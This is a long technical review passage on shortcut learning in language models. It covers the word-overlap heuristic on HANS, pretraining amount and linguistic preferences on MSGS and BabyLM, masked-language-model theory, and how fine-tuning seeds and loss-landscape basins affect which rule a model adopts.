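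Training models to follow instructions, a different kind of further training, reduces the influence of word overlap but does not remove it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 before and after this training. They tested whether a model's vector for a sentence was closer to the vector for a paraphrase in different words or to the vector for a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Instruction training improved the results mainly in the upper half of the network. On the harder of the two datasets, the models still often placed the sentence with a different meaning closer, even in the top layers.

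## The view that pretraining decides which features a model prefers

RoBERTa's advantage over BERT on HANS probably comes from its pretraining, which differs from BERT's in several ways. Warstadt and colleagues varied mainly the amount of pretraining text and used the ambiguous MSGS tasks to see which rule each model would adopt. They concluded that a model learns to recognise grammatical features long before it learns to prefer them to surface cues.

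### Pretraining RoBERTa on more and more text

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They trained 25 models on each of the three smaller amounts and 10 on the largest, then kept the three from each amount that best predicted hidden words in held-out text. This left 12 models. They added RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two RoBERTa models that Liu and colleagues released, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

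The linguistic features in MSGS are adjectives, main verbs in "-ing", irregular past-tense verbs and the control construction. In a control construction such as "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the eager one and the sleeper. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same but isn't a control construction, because "likely" describes the whole situation and not Sue. The surface features are sentence length, the presence of "the", whether "the" comes first, whether it comes before "a", and title case (Like This).

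The researchers ran each of the 20 ambiguous tasks with no counterexamples and at three levels of inoculation, added the nine control tasks, and repeated everything at three learning rates for all 13 models:

$$13 \times 3 \times (20 \times 4 + 9) = 3{,}471 \text{ fine-tuning runs}$$

A result counted only if the model, at the same learning rate, scored a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7 on the control tasks for both features. That is about 85% accuracy when the errors are split evenly between the two labels.

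| Pretraining text | Features the models could not reliably learn | Counterexamples needed before the linguistic rule begins to win (out of 10,000 training sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Adjectives, control construction | More than 100, if it ever wins |
| 10 million words | Adjectives, control construction | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million words | None | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | None | Between 10 and 30 |
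| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | None | The change is already under way at 0 |

Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic rule, and even it often adopted the surface rule. The other models mostly followed the surface rule.

Results on single tasks show the same order. In one task, a model can classify sentences by whether they contain an irregular past-tense verb or by whether they are in title case. RoBERTa-base adopted the grammatical rule after 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to adopt it reliably. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped relying on title case but never adopted the grammatical rule, much like the smaller BERT on HANS.

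### Recognising a feature and preferring it

Models learned to extract linguistic features with far less pretraining than they needed to prefer them. A million words of pretraining was enough to pass the control tasks for irregular verbs and "-ing" main verbs, and 100 million was enough for the other two features. A general preference for linguistic rules appeared only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pretraining needed for a linguistic preference goes into learning which features matter rather than learning to extract them.

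The control tasks don't fully support that wording. They show that a model can learn a feature when nothing else predicts the label, but not how easily. A model pretrained on 100 million words and one pretrained on 30 billion might both pass, even if the second could learn to pick out the main verb from far fewer examples. If models favour whichever feature is easier to extract, as Lovering and colleagues argue, further pretraining could change a model's preference just by making grammatical features easier to extract, without the model separately learning which features matter.

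The preference also depends heavily on the surface cue. Most of the models ignored sentence length and adopted the linguistic rule even without counterexamples. The models favored title case most strongly, followed by the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". Warstadt and colleagues don't test why, but one plausible reason is that title case changes nearly every word, whereas to use length a model has to count words and compare the total with a threshold. Title case would then be more available, in Hermann and colleagues' terms. These results suggest that models begin with a preference for some surface cues rather than for surface cues in general.

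RoBERTa-base's most impressive results were on tasks where the presence of "the" predicted every training label. Spotting the word requires no grammar, but RoBERTa-base still usually chose the linguistic rule without any counterexamples, which none of the other 12 models did.

### What "eventually" refers to

The paper's subtitle is "RoBERTa Acquires a Preference for Linguistic Generalizations (Eventually)". "Eventually" refers to pretraining, not to a model starting fine-tuning with the shortcut and switching to the linguistic rule later. Each model in the study went through the same short fine-tuning, five passes in batches of 16, or about 3,100 updates for 10,000 sentences. The researchers compared different pretrained models at the end of fine-tuning and did not follow any one model through it.

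Warstadt and colleagues tried longer fine-tuning in pilot experiments and found it no more effective. The two-feature classifier predicts this result when no example contradicts the shortcut. With inoculation, some examples do contradict it, so longer fine-tuning could well reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs. They give no figures for the pilots, so it's unclear whether they tested this.

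Their results are therefore compatible with Bandel and colleagues' finding that longer fine-tuning weakens the overlap heuristic on MNLI, which does contain exceptions.

RoBERTa-base, which both studies tested, had the strongest linguistic preference on MSGS. That preference did not stop it from adopting a shortcut on a real task. After one pass over MNLI, it followed the overlap heuristic almost every time. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and suggest that inference depends on a mixture of syntax, meaning and world knowledge, and that preferring such a complex feature would take more pretraining than preferring "-ing" verbs.

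### How much the MSGS evidence can support

All the sentences come from templates, but this probably matters less than it seems. The researchers also tested the models on new templates, and they varied the clause order so that a simpler rule, such as checking the first verb, could not replace finding the main verb. The bigger problem is that both rules fit the training labels perfectly, which is rare in natural data.

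Warstadt and colleagues tested only a small number of features, and they caution against strong conclusions about which linguistic features RoBERTa prefers. The average score depends on which cues they included. If they had replaced title case with another cue as weak as sentence length, every model would have appeared to prefer linguistic features more strongly.

The evidence is thinnest at the most important point, because only one model had seen more than a billion words. That model also differs from the others in more than the amount of text. Liu and colleagues trained it with their own recipe and added news, web pages and stories to the Wikipedia articles and books used for the others. Any of these differences could have contributed to its linguistic preference. None of the models saw between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the amount at which the preference appears is uncertain by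 a factor of 30.

The comparison between 100 million and 1 billion words is better controlled. Two of the three models in each group had the same number of parameters, batch size and limit on training steps, so the billion-word models most likely needed fewer counterexamples because they were pretrained on more text. The 1-million-word models had only 45 million parameters, while all the others had 125 million, so their size might partly explain why they failed to adopt the linguistic rule.

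### The same amount of text, different preferences

If the amount of pretraining text determined which features a model prefers, models pretrained on the same words should have similar preferences. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on roughly as much language as a child hears, offers a way to check this. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023. Teams could use 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The organisers announced MSGS as a test two weeks before the deadline, to keep teams from tailoring their models to it. They used six of the ambiguous tasks, without inoculation, and five controls.

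These are average linguistic bias scores on the six ambiguous tasks, as reported by Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, and, for BootBERT, by Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (organisers' baseline) | -0.67 | -0.66 |
| T5 (organisers' baseline) | -0.68 | -0.57 |
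| OPT (organisers' baseline) | -0.64 | -0.44 |
| LTG-BERT | -0.43 | -0.42 |
| ELC-BERT | -0.45 | -0.26 |
| BootBERT | -0.77 | -0.68 |

Every score is negative, so every model preferred surface cues overall, as expected from the 2020 results for this much text. Ten times as much text made almost no difference to RoBERTa's score, but at 100 million words the scores of different designs ranged from -0.68 to -0.26.

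The organisers' baselines and the BERT variants are hard to compare because they differ in training time as well as design. The baselines made 20 passes over the text, while ELC-BERT made more than 450 in the larger track and more than 2,000 in the smaller one. Comparisons among the BERT variants are more informative. LTG-BERT, which the other two variants build on, adapts BERT to small datasets, with changes to its normalisation, activation function and handling of word positions. It also hides runs of neighbouring words during training instead of single tokens.

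ELC-BERT changes the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is the plain sum of everything the earlier layers produced. In ELC-BERT, the input to layer $n$ is a weighted average of the earlier outputs,

$$h_{\text{in}}^{n} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\alpha_{i,n}\,h_{\text{out}}^{i}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\alpha_{i,n} = 1$$

and the network learns the weights $\alpha_{i,n}$ during pretraining. Charpentier and Samuel found that this raised the score at 100 million words from -0.42 to -0.26, a difference they report as statistically significant. A variant that also rescales each layer's output to the same length reached -0.13.

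BootBERT mainly changes the training objective. Besides predicting hidden words, the network has to reproduce the vectors that a second network, which can see those words, computes for them. The second network is a slowly updated average of the first. This improved the model on ordinary language tasks, raising its MNLI accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points, but its linguistic bias score fell from -0.43 to -0.68. Samuel could not tell which part of the method was responsible. The result suggests that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to which features a model prefers.

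Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ELC-BERT improved on LTG-BERT mostly where the linguistic feature was the form of the main verb. With "the" as the competing cue, ELC-BERT scored -0.01 on that feature, compared with -0.72 for LTG-BERT. On the control construction with the same cue, ELC-BERT did worse, scoring -0.64 compared with -0.42. The -0.01 is an average across runs with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from -1 to 1, so most runs must have scored near one extreme or the other. The same pretrained model therefore adopted the linguistic rule in some runs and the surface rule in others, depending on the random seed and the learning rate.

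The official competition scores are much higher, at 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.58 for Contextualizer, a model that saw the same passages many times in different combinations. But these scores average over all the subtasks, so they appear to include the controls, which don't measure preference. According to Samuel, the official procedure also used the same examples to choose settings and to measure the final result, and ignored variation between runs.

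The organisers also tested two models with much more pretraining. RoBERTa-base scored 0.24, and Llama 2, a next-word model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, scored 0.26. If both models passed the five controls perfectly and all 11 subtasks counted equally, their averages on the ambiguous tasks would be about -0.39 and -0.36. These are rough estimates, and weaker results on the controls would raise them. Still, they are no evidence that increasing pretraining from billions of words to trillions produces a strong general preference for grammar. They also look worse than RoBERTa-base's results in 2020, perhaps partly because the BabyLM selection leaves out sentence length, the cue that models ignore most readily.

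Later rounds of the competition don't resolve this. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports that the 2025 round was the first to limit the number of passes over the text, which rules out the very long pretraining of the 2023 winners. It also describes a model that beat the organisers' baseline by masking difficult words with a different probability from easy ones. This was a good opportunity to retest how the masking method affects a model's preferences, but the official 2026 tasks, as listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), do not include MSGS. They do include fine-tuning on MNLI, but ordinary MNLI accuracy reveals little about shortcuts.

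### Why predicting hidden words might protect against shortcuts

None of these experiments explains why pretraining would make a model rely less on a surface cue. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) offers a mathematical argument for why this would happen with one kind of cue, a single word that often appears with a label.

Let $X_1$ be the cue word, $X_2$ the rest of the sentence and $Y$ the label. Suppose the rest of the sentence fully determines the label, while the cue only predicts it most of the time. A classifier trained from scratch will tend to use the cue, because a single word is much simpler than a whole context. A masked language model, however, has learned to hide the cue and estimate its probability from the context:

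$$\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$$

Chiang proves that if this estimate is perfect, it contains at least as much information about the label as the cue itself does:

$$I(\Pi;Y) \geq I(X_1;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The theorem is correct, although one step of the published proof applies the labeling function to the wrong variable. Given $\Pi$, the context gives no further information about which word fills the gap. The label depends only on the context, so it gives none either. $\Pi$ therefore already contains all the information that the cue gives about the label.

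For example, suppose a set of film reviews is half positive and half negative, and an actor's name appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. Whether the name appears predicts the label with 90% accuracy and provides 0.53 bits of information about it. If the masked language model has learned these frequencies, it gives the name a probability of 0.9 in any positive context and 0.1 in any negative one. That probability identifies the label every time, so it provides the full 1 bit. This holds even for a positive review that doesn't mention the actor, because the name is still likely in that context.

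A feature can be informative and still be hard to learn. Chiang's other main theorem addresses this by constructing a simple classifier from $\Pi$,

$$h(y \mid \Pi) = \sum_{x} P(y \mid X_1 = x)\,\Pi(x)$$

which takes no more examples to learn, asymptotically, than a classifier that uses the cue, and has an expected loss at least as low. In the film example, it gives a positive review a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of being positive.

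The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but doesn't show that gradient descent will find it. In practice, fine-tuning also leaves the cue visible, and the classifier uses the network's internal vectors instead of its word predictions. Chiang acknowledges both gaps and notes that the cue can influence the model's predictions for other words in the sentence, so the classifier could pick up the shortcut from those predictions.

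The theorem also requires $\Pi$ to reflect how the cue and the context occur together in the task's own data, which ordinary pretraining doesn't ensure. In the film example, pretraining on Wikipedia would give a model no basis for predicting the actor's name in positive reviews. Chiang's experiments avoid this problem by pretraining on the task's own sentences, so they most closely resemble continued pretraining on the target data before fine-tuning.

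One experiment was on detecting hate speech. In the training data, words such as "woman", "gay" and "black" appeared disproportionately in hateful posts, so a classifier could learn to treat the words themselves as hateful. The other was on finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, where a classifier could memorise names from the training data instead of using the context. Chiang reset all of BERT's layers except the word embeddings, pretrained the network on the task's sentences under different masking rules, and then fine-tuned it.

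| Pretraining | Harmless posts with identity words labelled hateful | F1 score on unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Cue words never masked | 32.5% | 53.2 |
| Cue words sometimes masked, same number of masked words overall | 25.7% | 56.5 |

Masking the cue words helped on both tasks, as the theory predicts, but most of the benefit of pretraining remained when the network never had to predict them. In the hate-speech task, pretraining lowered the error rate by 20.6 points, 6.8 of them from masking the cue words. For unfamiliar names, masking accounted for 3.3 of the 17.8 points. So Chiang's mechanism seems to be real, but it explains a third or less of the improvement.

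The mechanism also doesn't require grammar, because a model can predict a missing word largely from the words nearby. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) pretrained models on sentences with scrambled word order and concluded that masked language models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together, not by discovering syntax. Pretraining could therefore protect a model from a single misleading word without making it prefer syntactic rules. The theory also doesn't cover the overlap heuristic, which depends on a relation between two sentences.

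### A shortcut that appears and weakens during pretraining

More recent work on next-word models has looked for shortcuts during pretraining. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model that takes the shortcut ignores "not" and prefers a word associated with amphibians, such as "frog", over a correct answer such as "mammal". The researchers wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, with and without the negation, and compared the scores models gave to one right and one wrong answer.

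Across a series of checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining, accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. The final model was right on 96.3% of the prompts without negation but only 54.0% of those with it, where choosing at random would give 50%.

Adding "not" moved the scores towards the correct answer in 97.8% of cases, though often not far enough, so the 54% doesn't mean that the model was guessing. If a model favours "frog" by five points without "not" and by one point with it, it has responded to the negation but still gives the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the middle and later layers, which raised the score of the associated word. When they stopped those layers from bringing in information from most of the prompt, OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts rose to 68.7%. They chose the best starting layer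 using the same prompts, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

The fall and partial recovery resemble the training of the two-feature classifier, in which the shortcut grows quickly and the better feature catches up later. In OLMo 2, the better feature hadn't fully caught up by the end of pretraining. This supports the idea that pretraining can both create a shortcut and weaken it. But the experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it can't show which rule the later checkpoints would adopt if fine-tuned on labelled data.

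### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) directly compares how pretraining and fine-tuning influence cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. The paper measures a bias as the difference between a model's answers to a neutral prompt and its answers to one designed to trigger the bias, on a scale from -1 to 1.

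They used two models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets their developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar patterns of bias. If they came from pretraining, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model should have similar patterns whichever dataset was used.

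The patterns followed pretraining more closely than instruction data. The average distance between models was 12% greater when their pretraining differed than when it was the same. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. The researchers found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

The groups differ, but only slightly. The silhouette score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are tight and far apart. It was 0.10 when the models were grouped by pretraining and 0.03 when they were grouped by instruction data. Much of the variation must come from other sources, including the random seed.

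Before fine-tuning, T5 and OLMo showed almost no belief bias on valid arguments, with scores of -0.03 and 0.04. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, they scored 0.50 and -0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretraining. So pretraining seems to have left the two models with different tendencies that became visible only once fine-tuning began. Warstadt and colleagues found something similar with MSGS, where models differed in which rule they adopted from the same labels.

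The comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining text from that of model design, because T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, size and training objective. The main experiment also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, which may limit how far fine-tuning can change a model. The Llama 2 and Mistral results reduce this concern, because those models were fully fine-tuned. A cognitive bias also differs from the shortcuts in MNLI or MSGS, where a cue predicts the labels in the training data. The study therefore supports the general claim that pretraining shapes what a model learns from fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how many counterexamples would overcome that influence.

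## The view that some fine-tuning runs stay with the shortcut

Pretraining can't explain every difference, because models that start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same data can still end up using different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Their accuracy on HANS pairs that break a heuristic varied far more:

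| HANS pairs that break a heuristic | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Overlap: noun inside a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Overlap: relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Overlap: two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Overlap: passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
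| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Every run correctly classified at least 93% of the overlap pairs that fit the heuristic, so the better runs had not improved simply by answering "non-entailment" more often. The best run averaged at least 74% over the pairs that fit the heuristic and those that didn't, while the worst averaged at most 52%. No seed improved accuracy on passives, which fits Min and colleagues' suggestion that BERT's representations lack some of the information that passives require.

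The single BERT in the original HANS experiment scored 16% on the overlap pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, about one standard deviation below the average of the 100 runs. Researchers who compare two training methods with one run each could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

Ordinary test scores do little to identify the better runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning the smaller BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average test score by only 0.09 percentage points. Most of the apparent variation between runs came from which examples were in the test set.

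McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many local minima that fit MNLI equally well, and that the seed determines which one a model reaches. If so, a run that lands in a bad minimum might stay there however long it trains.

### Measuring the barrier between two models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such minima among the same 100 models. They treated each model's weights as a point in a very large space and drew a straight line between two of these points. For models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the points on the line are

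$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

Each value of $\alpha$ gives a new network, whose loss the researchers measured on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss stays low all along the line, the two models are linearly connected and lie in the same basin, or region of low loss. If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The barrier height compares the loss at each point with a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends:

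$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\left[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right]$$

This measure can miss a barrier if the loss first falls and then rises. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.60, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier height is zero, but there is still a bump of 0.10 between the two low points. The convexity gap finds such bumps by taking the greatest barrier height on any part of the line:

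$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\beta,\delta}\ \mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\delta), \qquad 0 \leq \beta,\delta \leq 1$$

Juneja and colleagues computed this gap for every pair of models and used spectral clustering to group models with small gaps between them. They repeated the procedure with 100 BERTs that they had fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs. The clustering used no challenge data, so the groups did not have to match the models' scores on HANS or PAWS.

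### Two clusters, both with heuristics

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS overlap pairs that break the heuristic (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Quora, ordinary pairs (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster contained 12 models, none of which scored above about 16% on the HANS overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues describe these models as relying on unordered sets of words. They call the larger cluster "syntax-aware", but its models averaged 30.1%, so a typical member still got most of these pairs wrong.

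The larger cluster also did worse on the constituent pairs that break the heuristic. The researchers argue that a model has to recognise clauses before it can adopt the rule that a sentence entails every clause inside it. On this account, the models in the larger cluster had moved from a heuristic about words to one about syntax.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The constituent pairs also have full word overlap, so a model that relied only on overlap would get them wrong too. The models in the smaller cluster may have detected words such as "if" in the premise but not which clause they belong to.

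The match on paraphrases is much less impressive than it sounds. The two clusters differ by only 0.012 in F1 on PAWS. About 28% of the pairs in that test are paraphrases, so a model that labelled every pair a paraphrase would have an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.28}{1 + 0.28} \approx 0.44$$

Neither cluster beats that score, if F1 has its usual meaning here. The clusters are also further apart on ordinary Quora pairs than on PAWS, relative to the variation within each cluster. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the PAWS heuristic may not correctly describe how the paraphrase models differ.

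### Do runs leave the smaller cluster?

Juneja and colleagues compared their paraphrase models at three stages of fine-tuning to find out whether the heuristic models just needed more training. Models near the boundary of the heuristic cluster tended to drift towards the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap a run.

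The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. All the runs lasted three epochs, and the standard BERT recipe lowers the learning rate towards zero by the end, so a model could appear to settle partly because its updates were getting smaller. The cluster that trapped runs fail to join also has PAWS scores almost as bad as theirs. The difference between clusters is much larger for the MNLI models, but the researchers did not track those models in this way.

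The word "trap" can also mislead, because a barrier on the straight line between two models doesn't rule out other paths. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between heuristic and generalising MNLI models along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The models therefore aren't in fully enclosed valleys, although gradient descent may never follow such a path.

Barriers can also appear between networks that compute the same thing with their internal units arranged differently. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching the neurons within each attention head, and found them already aligned. But *BUMP* (2026) describes later work by Theus and colleagues that connected transformers by allowing a wider range of rearrangements, so the neuron test isn't conclusive.

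The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a barrier indicates a difference in how two models make predictions. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that models without a linear connection use dissimilar mechanisms, and that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a model's reliance on a misleading cue. Similarly, *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) reports that small add-on modules trained in English are linearly connected to those trained in other languages for natural language inference, where skills carry over between languages, but not for mathematics.

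### What a median over six runs can hide

If some runs stay with the shortcut, longer training can't reliably fix every run. It could still help most of them, but we can't conclude more than that from the medians Bandel and colleagues reported. Suppose six long runs scored 5%, 8%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 80% on pairs that break the heuristic. The median would be 65%, even though two of the runs had hardly improved.

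Six runs are also too few to measure how common this is. If 12% of runs end up in the heuristic cluster, as on MNLI, six runs have about a 54% chance of including at least one. The chance of including three or more, enough to strongly affect the median, is about 3%.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile for RoBERTa. Bandel and colleagues saw one of their largest improvements in the smaller RoBERTa, where the late median was 76.8%, so at least three of the six runs scored that much or more. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, and these models did much better than BERT on the HANS overlap pairs. However, the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models, so a barrier doesn't always separate a model that uses the shortcut from one that doesn't.

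The evidence for runs that stay with the shortcut therefore comes mainly from the smaller BERT and covers only three epochs. The weights of the 100 MNLI models are public, so researchers could test the claim directly by training the 12 heuristic models for another ten epochs and reporting each run separately.

### What makes the runs differ

The MNLI runs differed in both the classification layer's starting weights and the data order, so they can't show which mattered more. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that both contributed to variation among fine-tuned BERTs.

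One experiment by Juneja and colleagues suggests that the classification layer contributes to the differences between runs. They first trained that layer alone, with BERT's weights fixed, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Training the layer alone is a convex problem with no separate local minima, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from a similar point. The gaps between models shrank and the strong clustering disappeared, but the HANS scores shifted only slightly, so the models did not become much better at syntax.

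Data order alone may be enough to separate fine-tuned models. In 48 runs on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the classification layer apparently started with the same weights each time, yet a barrier separated one model from all the others. That model did better than the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. One outlier is slim evidence, but it shows that a separated model isn't always the worst.

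The choice of pretrained model may determine how much the fine-tuning seed matters. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities in the same region of the world, then tested it on angles that combined cities from two regions. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%.

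They then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 different seeds each. Only models with middling scores varied much between seeds. If the same is true of language models, the smaller BERT may vary so much on HANS because its pretraining left it near a boundary between two rules. This is speculative, because the city task has no planted shortcut, and McCoy, Min and Linzen used only one pretrained BERT.

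Seed variation persists in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed affected a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or training recipe in the study.

### Shortcut learning as an evolutionary game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, explain mathematically how chance could determine which of two rules a network learns. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, updating the network's weights through the core feature or through the shortcut. The player's payoff is how much an update reduces the loss on that example, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more examples.

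The model assumes that the network has a separate subnetwork for each feature. Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ measure how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have had, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure how much they interfere with each other. The payoffs, apart from a common factor, are:

| Example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
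| Core | $1+\gamma w_s-w_c$ | $-\gamma(1+\gamma w_s-w_c)$ |
| Shortcut | $\gamma(1-w_s-\gamma w_c)$ | $1-w_s-\gamma w_c$ |

Take $\gamma = 0.5$, $w_c = 0$ and $w_s = 0.4$, so the network has begun to learn only the shortcut. The payoffs in the top row are 1.2 and -0.6, and those in the bottom row are 0.3 and 0.6. If a share $x$ of the examples uses the core strategy, the average payoffs are

$$\text{core: } 1.2x - 0.6(1-x), \qquad \text{shortcut: } 0.3x + 0.6(1-x)$$

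These are equal when $x$ is about 57%. Above that share, the core strategy spreads to every example, and below it, the shortcut does. So the same network trained on the same data can end in either state, depending on where training starts and on random disturbances.

Li and colleagues prove that the kind of randomness in training affects which strategy wins. Under their assumptions, the shortcut wins in the long run when every update uses the whole training set. In the numerical example, about 43% of the examples would have to switch by accident to move a population away from using only the core feature, compared with 57% to move one away from using only the shortcut. With small batches, the core strategy can spread even when it starts out rare, because a batch can by chance contain only examples that use it. Those examples earn 1.2 each, compared with 0.6 in a batch where all use the shortcut.

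The small-batch theorem doesn't explain why some runs stay with the shortcut. BERT is normally fine-tuned with batches of 32, so the theorem, taken literally, implies that every run should eventually adopt the core feature. However, it describes only the limit of endless training. Li and colleagues come closest to explaining these runs when they remark, separately from the theorem, that a network that learns the shortcut very thoroughly early on may be hard to steer away from it.

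The experiments in the paper use images and simulations, not language models. The images are handwritten digits in red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time. Training on the whole dataset at once gave a test accuracy of 97.10%, and batches of 128 gave 98.06%. The colour matched the label just as often in the test images, so this difference is weak evidence about reliance on the shortcut. The researchers measured reliance more directly and found that smaller batches reduced it, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Nobody appears to have tested whether batch size changes the share of BERT runs that stay with the overlap heuristic.

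### Can early checkpoints predict the outcome?

Juneja and colleagues suggest that early checkpoints could predict a run's final behaviour, because models near the centre of a cluster tend to stay there. They also found that convexity gaps computed from the training loss alone were related to HANS scores, so a prediction might not need any challenge data. But they measured that relationship in finished models and did not test how often predictions from early checkpoints were right. The method also needs other models for comparison, and runs near a cluster boundary are the most likely to change cluster, so their outcomes are the most uncertain.

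Experiments on small next-word models are another reason for caution. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned the grammatical rule moves the main "does" to the front, while one that has learned the surface rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. The training examples of questions fit both rules, but the models also learned to copy statements, which contained varying amounts of evidence for each rule.

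Researchers trained 50 models on each of five data mixtures and checked accuracy every 2,000 steps. In some runs, accuracy on the challenge sentences stabilized, always at either 0% or 100%. In others, it fluctuated throughout training, even though accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady. When the data contained evidence for both rules, runs with different seeds could settle on opposite rules. An early checkpoint might predict the final accuracy of a stable run well, but in an unstable run, accuracy could change greatly by the next checkpoint.

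Attempts to predict before fine-tuning which models will generalise have had limited success. Yang and Park ranked their 278 pretrained models with a linear probe. The top tenth included 7 of the 15 models that later generalised best, whereas a random tenth would include one or two. The ranking is useful for choosing which models to try first, but fine-tuning only the top tenth would miss more than half of the best ones.

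## How much counterexamples in the training data matter

When a model drops the overlap heuristic during long fine-tuning on MNLI, the cause could be its pretraining or the few training pairs that contradict the heuristic. In the two-feature example, only the counterexamples could make the classifier stop using the shortcut. A pretrained model might not need them, because grammar may already be easy for it to use. The direct test is to remove the counterexamples from the training data and see whether the model still does well on examples where the shortcut fails.

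*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, by Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, reports that test. They first found 727 pairs in MNLI, or 0.19% of the training set, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because the two groups treated details such as punctuation and capital letters differently. In Quora Question Pairs, Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs of questions with the same words but different meanings.

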